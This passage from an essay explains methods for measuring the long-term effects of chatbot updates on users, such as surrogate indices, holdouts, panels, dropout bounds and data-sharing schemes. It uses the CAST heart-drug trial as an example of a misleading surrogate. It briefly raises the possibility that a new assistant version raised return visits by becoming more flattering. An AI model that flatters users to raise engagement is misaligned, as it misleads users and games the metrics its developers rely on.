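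*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that most of the firms kept to the lottery for the full six months. On average, 38% of the workers with a licence used Copilot in a given week, so the difference between the groups understates its effect on the people who used it. If Copilot saved each of them an hour a week, the average difference would be about 23 minutes. Workers without a licence could also use ChatGPT, which may have narrowed the difference further. The researchers tracked emails, meetings and documents, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone had become lonelier or less able to write a report alone.

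Shorter tests remain common. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of an assistant already in public use for three weeks, with about 6,700 users on each. The share of users who came back within seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version. Users also agreed with it more and disagreed with it less. Its answers may have been better, or it may have become more flattering, and a week of return visits can't show which.

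A chatbot developer that wanted a longer holdout would have to keep the old model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* cites an OpenAI developer who explained that retraining GPT-4o could not recreate its character, because random factors shape each training run.

### Predicting a year from four weeks

Developers replace models too often to wait a year for every result. They can instead use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome that matters more. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements, S, into one prediction of the later outcome, Y:

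1. In older data that include both S and Y, estimate h(s) = E[Y | S = s], the average later outcome among people whose early measurements were s.
2. In a new experiment, measure S for each person and look up the matching value of h.
3. Subtract the average h in the old-version group from the average h in the new-version group.

Suppose older data show that people who rely heavily on a chatbot after four weeks average 7 points on a loneliness scale a year later, and everyone else averages 5. If a new version raises the share of heavy users from 10% to 15%, the predicted average loneliness score rises from 5.2 to 5.3, an effect of 0.1 points (2 × 0.05).

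The prediction is right only if the new version affects loneliness solely through heavy reliance. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that reliance and loneliness must have no hidden common cause. The older data must also still describe the people in the new experiment. The developer would predict 0.1 in each row of this table.

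| What is really happening | True effect on loneliness |
|---|---|
| Heavy reliance causes the whole 2-point difference | 0.1 |
| It causes only 0.5 points, and the rest exists because lonely people rely on chatbots more | 0.025 |
| It causes all 2 points, and the new version also makes everyone 0.2 points lonelier in another way | 0.3 |
| It causes all 2 points, and the new version also makes everyone 0.2 points less lonely in another way | −0.1 |

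The second row is a serious possibility, since none of the longer studies of chatbot use could tell the two directions apart. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on ads at the music service Pandora, where estimates from ordinary user records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an extension that allows for hidden causes but requires further assumptions.

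The method can work well under better conditions. Athey and colleagues tested it on a California job-training programme from the 1980s, for which they had nine years of results. In Riverside County, the programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated h from people in three other places, then predicted the nine-year effect in Riverside using only its first 18 months of data. They predicted 6.1 points, while assuming that the effect in those 18 months would last gave 11.7 points.

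Their early measurements were mostly of employment and earnings, which are early values of the outcome itself. Heavy reliance on a chatbot is not an early value of loneliness, so a developer would do better to ask people about loneliness at four weeks too and include the answers in S. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms find it hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome they care about. They mostly judge it by whether it leads to the right decision, and even the figure of 11.7 would have met that standard.

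A developer needs at least a few long experiments to check whether an index works for chatbots at all. The index can also stop working once staff try to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that knows activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. That raises day-7 activity without doing much for day-60 activity.

### CAST, a surrogate that pointed the wrong way

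After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs flecainide and encainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing whether they did in 1987. US regulators had approved flecainide two years earlier for a dangerous rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

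The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate measure. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers could not explain how the drugs had killed people.

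The older observation was correct, since patients with more extra beats did die more often. But the drugs changed the risk of death through something other than the extra beats, as the new version does in the last two rows of the table. More data on untreated patients could not have revealed this.

A chatbot developer could make the same mistake with a limit on long sessions. Heavy reliance would fall from 10% to 5%, and the index would predict less loneliness. But if the heaviest users moved to a rival app with fewer safeguards, they could end up worse off while the developer's figures improved.

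CAST doesn't discredit every surrogate, or even every use of flecainide. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied CAST's result to heart conditions that the trial didn't study. Platforms need similar caution, because an index that works for changes to notifications may fail for a change to a ranking algorithm.

### Asking people later

A developer can also ask users how things turned out. BITE, the browser extension that collected second ratings, waited for an email on the same subject. A developer could choose conversations at random when they take place, ask users for permission to keep them, and ask those users after one, six and twelve months whether they followed the advice and what happened.

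A random sample of all chats would contain very few about cancelling insurance, so the developer should take extra samples from subjects where mistakes appear late, such as money, health and law. Even then, it would need to survey many people. If 5,000 users received the same advice as the woman in the example, half followed it, and 1% of those who did had a serious loss within a year, the survey could find at most 25 cases.

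Later ratings may also rise through familiarity alone, regardless of the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over successive sessions, participants in every group came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Comparing users of two versions after the same number of sessions would remove most of this effect.

Users may not connect changes in their loneliness or skill with any one conversation. To measure these changes, a developer needs a *panel*, a group of people who agree to answer the same questions repeatedly. The panel is more informative if the developer links people's answers to their usage. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and used software to analyse over 3 million conversations for emotional content.

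Panels have their own biases. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that people who know researchers are recording their chats may use a chatbot differently, and that those willing to take part may not be typical. The developer also has to keep in touch with panel members who stop using the product, since their accounts will no longer show how they are doing.

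Official records can include later outcomes for people who never answer a survey. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave patients a chatbot for a single medical visit. Three to six months later, their care records showed no detectable change in how often they saw a doctor, but an effect on diagnostic testing remained. The chatbot's log could not have shown this because the patients' access ended with the visit.

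### Experiments in which people stop

Researchers can pay some users to stop using AI, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks, but they can't randomly assign people to have never used it. Zhao and colleagues balanced their two groups by how heavily people used AI and how long they had held an account, and recorded the first day anyone broke the rule.

Such experiments need many participants because the effects are small. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with people who left for one week. Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved an index of emotional wellbeing by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook and Instagram trials had nearly 20,000 and 15,500 participants, according to Northeastern University.

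A smaller study can compare each person with themselves at different times. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* takes participants through normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block and a return to normal use within about two weeks. It tests their thinking in the laboratory during that time. But people may do better in later phases because they have practised the tests.

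All these experiments measure what changes when people stop using AI, which may differ from what changed when they started. If three years of AI use have weakened a programmer's skills, two weeks without it won't restore them. The experiment would find no benefit from stopping, and readers could wrongly conclude that AI had done no harm. The first days without AI may also be unpleasant only because people have not yet rebuilt their old habits.

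### What the missing people could change

When people drop out of a panel or an experiment, the developer can calculate the harm rate twice, first assuming that none of the missing people were harmed and then assuming that all of them were. This gives a lower and an upper limit on the rate.

*Living with AI Companions* reached 439 of its 1,182 original participants a year later. If 110 of them had said that chatbots had made their lives worse, that would be 25% of those who answered, but the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 9% to 72%, depending on the 743 people who weren't reached. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout instead of calculating such a range. The correction gives a more precise answer but requires assumptions about why people left.

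The gap between the limits equals the share of people missing, which here makes it 63 percentage points. For a difference between two groups, the gap is the sum of the two groups' missing shares. In the final survey by Zhao and colleagues, 14% of one group and 26% of the other were missing, so the limits on the difference in a yes-or-no outcome would be 40 percentage points apart.

Worst-case limits require no assumption about who left, but they are often too wide to be useful. When Athey and colleagues dropped the assumption that the training programme affected employment only through the early outcomes they measured, the possible effect ranged from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. If an outcome has no maximum, such as money lost, there may be no limits at all.

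Reaching some of the missing participants helps more than any formula. Suppose the developer picked 100 of the 743 missing participants at random and reached 80 of them. Those 80 could represent about 80% of the missing group, which would narrow the gap from 63 points to about 13, plus a margin for sampling error.

### Setting review dates before launch

Late evidence is useful only if someone acts on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's month-long trial with MIT led safety researchers to suggest reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. The researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The company took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

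A developer can make this less likely by writing down, before a launch, what it expects, when it will check and what result would make it change the product. Suppose it predicts that a model will seriously harm 20 in every 10,000 users within two years, and follows a panel of 5,000 users alongside a comparison group. If the prediction is right, the panel will contain 10 such cases by the end of the two years.

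| Review | Share of harms expected by then | Expected cases in the panel | Chance of no cases if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 1 | 37% |
| 12 months | 30% | 3 | 5% |
| 24 months | 100% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

Given the figures in this table, finding no harms at six months is little reassurance. The figures assume that the panel detects every harm. If it detects only half, the chance of finding none at twelve months rises from 5% to 22%.

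Frequent reviews increase the risk of a false alarm. If five independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%, so the developer should require stronger evidence at each early review. Medical trials already do this. CAST stopped giving patients flecainide and encainide after an interim analysis in 1989, because the people running the trial were prepared to act on the result. At a company, a review may change nothing unless someone with authority over the product has agreed to do the same.

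### Privacy and the people in the experiment

Nearly all these methods require a developer to know who used which version a year ago, but many users would prefer it not to keep such records. The developer rarely needs whole conversations, which reduces the conflict. A holdout requires only a list of who had which version. For the insurance advice, the developer could keep the note "suggested cancelling home cover" and delete the chat within 30 days. However, it would have to decide in advance which notes to keep, and it could not search the deleted chats for harms that nobody had expected.

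Mitchell and colleagues suggest local differential privacy, which adds random noise to people's data before anyone collects them. In a simple version, each user secretly tosses a coin before answering whether a chatbot has harmed them. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer yes or no at random. If 30% answer yes, the developer can work out that the true rate is about 10%, because 25% of all users will have said yes by chance. No single answer reveals much about the person who gave it, but the developer needs about nine times as many answers for the same precision.

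Holdouts also expose some users to more risk than others. If the new version handles suicidal users better, the holdout group goes without that added protection, while everyone else bears the risk if the old version is safer. A random comparison is easiest to defend when the developer doesn't know which version is better and users can leave the group. Once a version has a known and serious fault, keeping people on it to see what happens in the second year would be indefensible, even though nobody may have measured effects that late.

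Taking AI away from participants can also harm them. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew sadder about losing their chatbots as the trial neared its end, and someone who depends on a companion app could react far worse. Researchers should probably exclude people in crisis from experiments that block access, although this leaves out some of the people who most need studying. Simulated users, like those in the hindsight training of shopping chatbots, avoid this danger, but Mitchell and colleagues note that simulations can't reveal risks missing from the simulating model's training data.

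A lottery for early access causes fewer problems. Microsoft's experiment withheld little, because the firms couldn't have bought Copilot for everyone. A developer that plans to release a feature over three months could give users access in random order and compare early users with late ones. The comparison ends when the last group joins, but the developer can survey both groups again a year later, as with any other A/B test.

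### Who should hold the data

Developers have the chats and the records of who used which version, and only they can run a holdout inside their own products. They also have a financial interest in the result. Outsiders have much less to work with. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked public reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app available at the time. Such data can show that complaints rose after an update, but not what happened to any one user.

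In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should require companies to monitor released models and give vetted researchers access. They point out that the UK's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from card companies. They also warn that governments scanning people's chats would limit political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose that governments connect information about where companies use AI, how people use it and what harm follows. The EU's AI Act requires some monitoring but doesn't specify how to analyse the results.

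Independent researchers have less reason to favour either side, but they depend on others for access. Mitchell and colleagues describe one way around this, in which users donate anonymised copies of their chats. Donors choose to take part, so they may not be typical users. Anonymised chats are also hard to link to anything that happens to the donor later.

Dividing the data would reduce the risks of each arrangement. The developer could keep the chats and send a statistics office only coded identities and the model version each person used. The office could add outcomes such as hospital visits or unemployment, and researchers could analyse the combined file without seeing a name or a conversation. The developer would be unable to hide a bad result, and the government would never receive the chats. Users would still have to trust that nobody would reverse the codes, so the scheme should include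 only people who agree to it.

Linked records would not capture every harm. The woman who had cancelled her insurance policy could not file a claim for her burst pipe, so insurance records would not show what it cost her, and someone would have to ask her.
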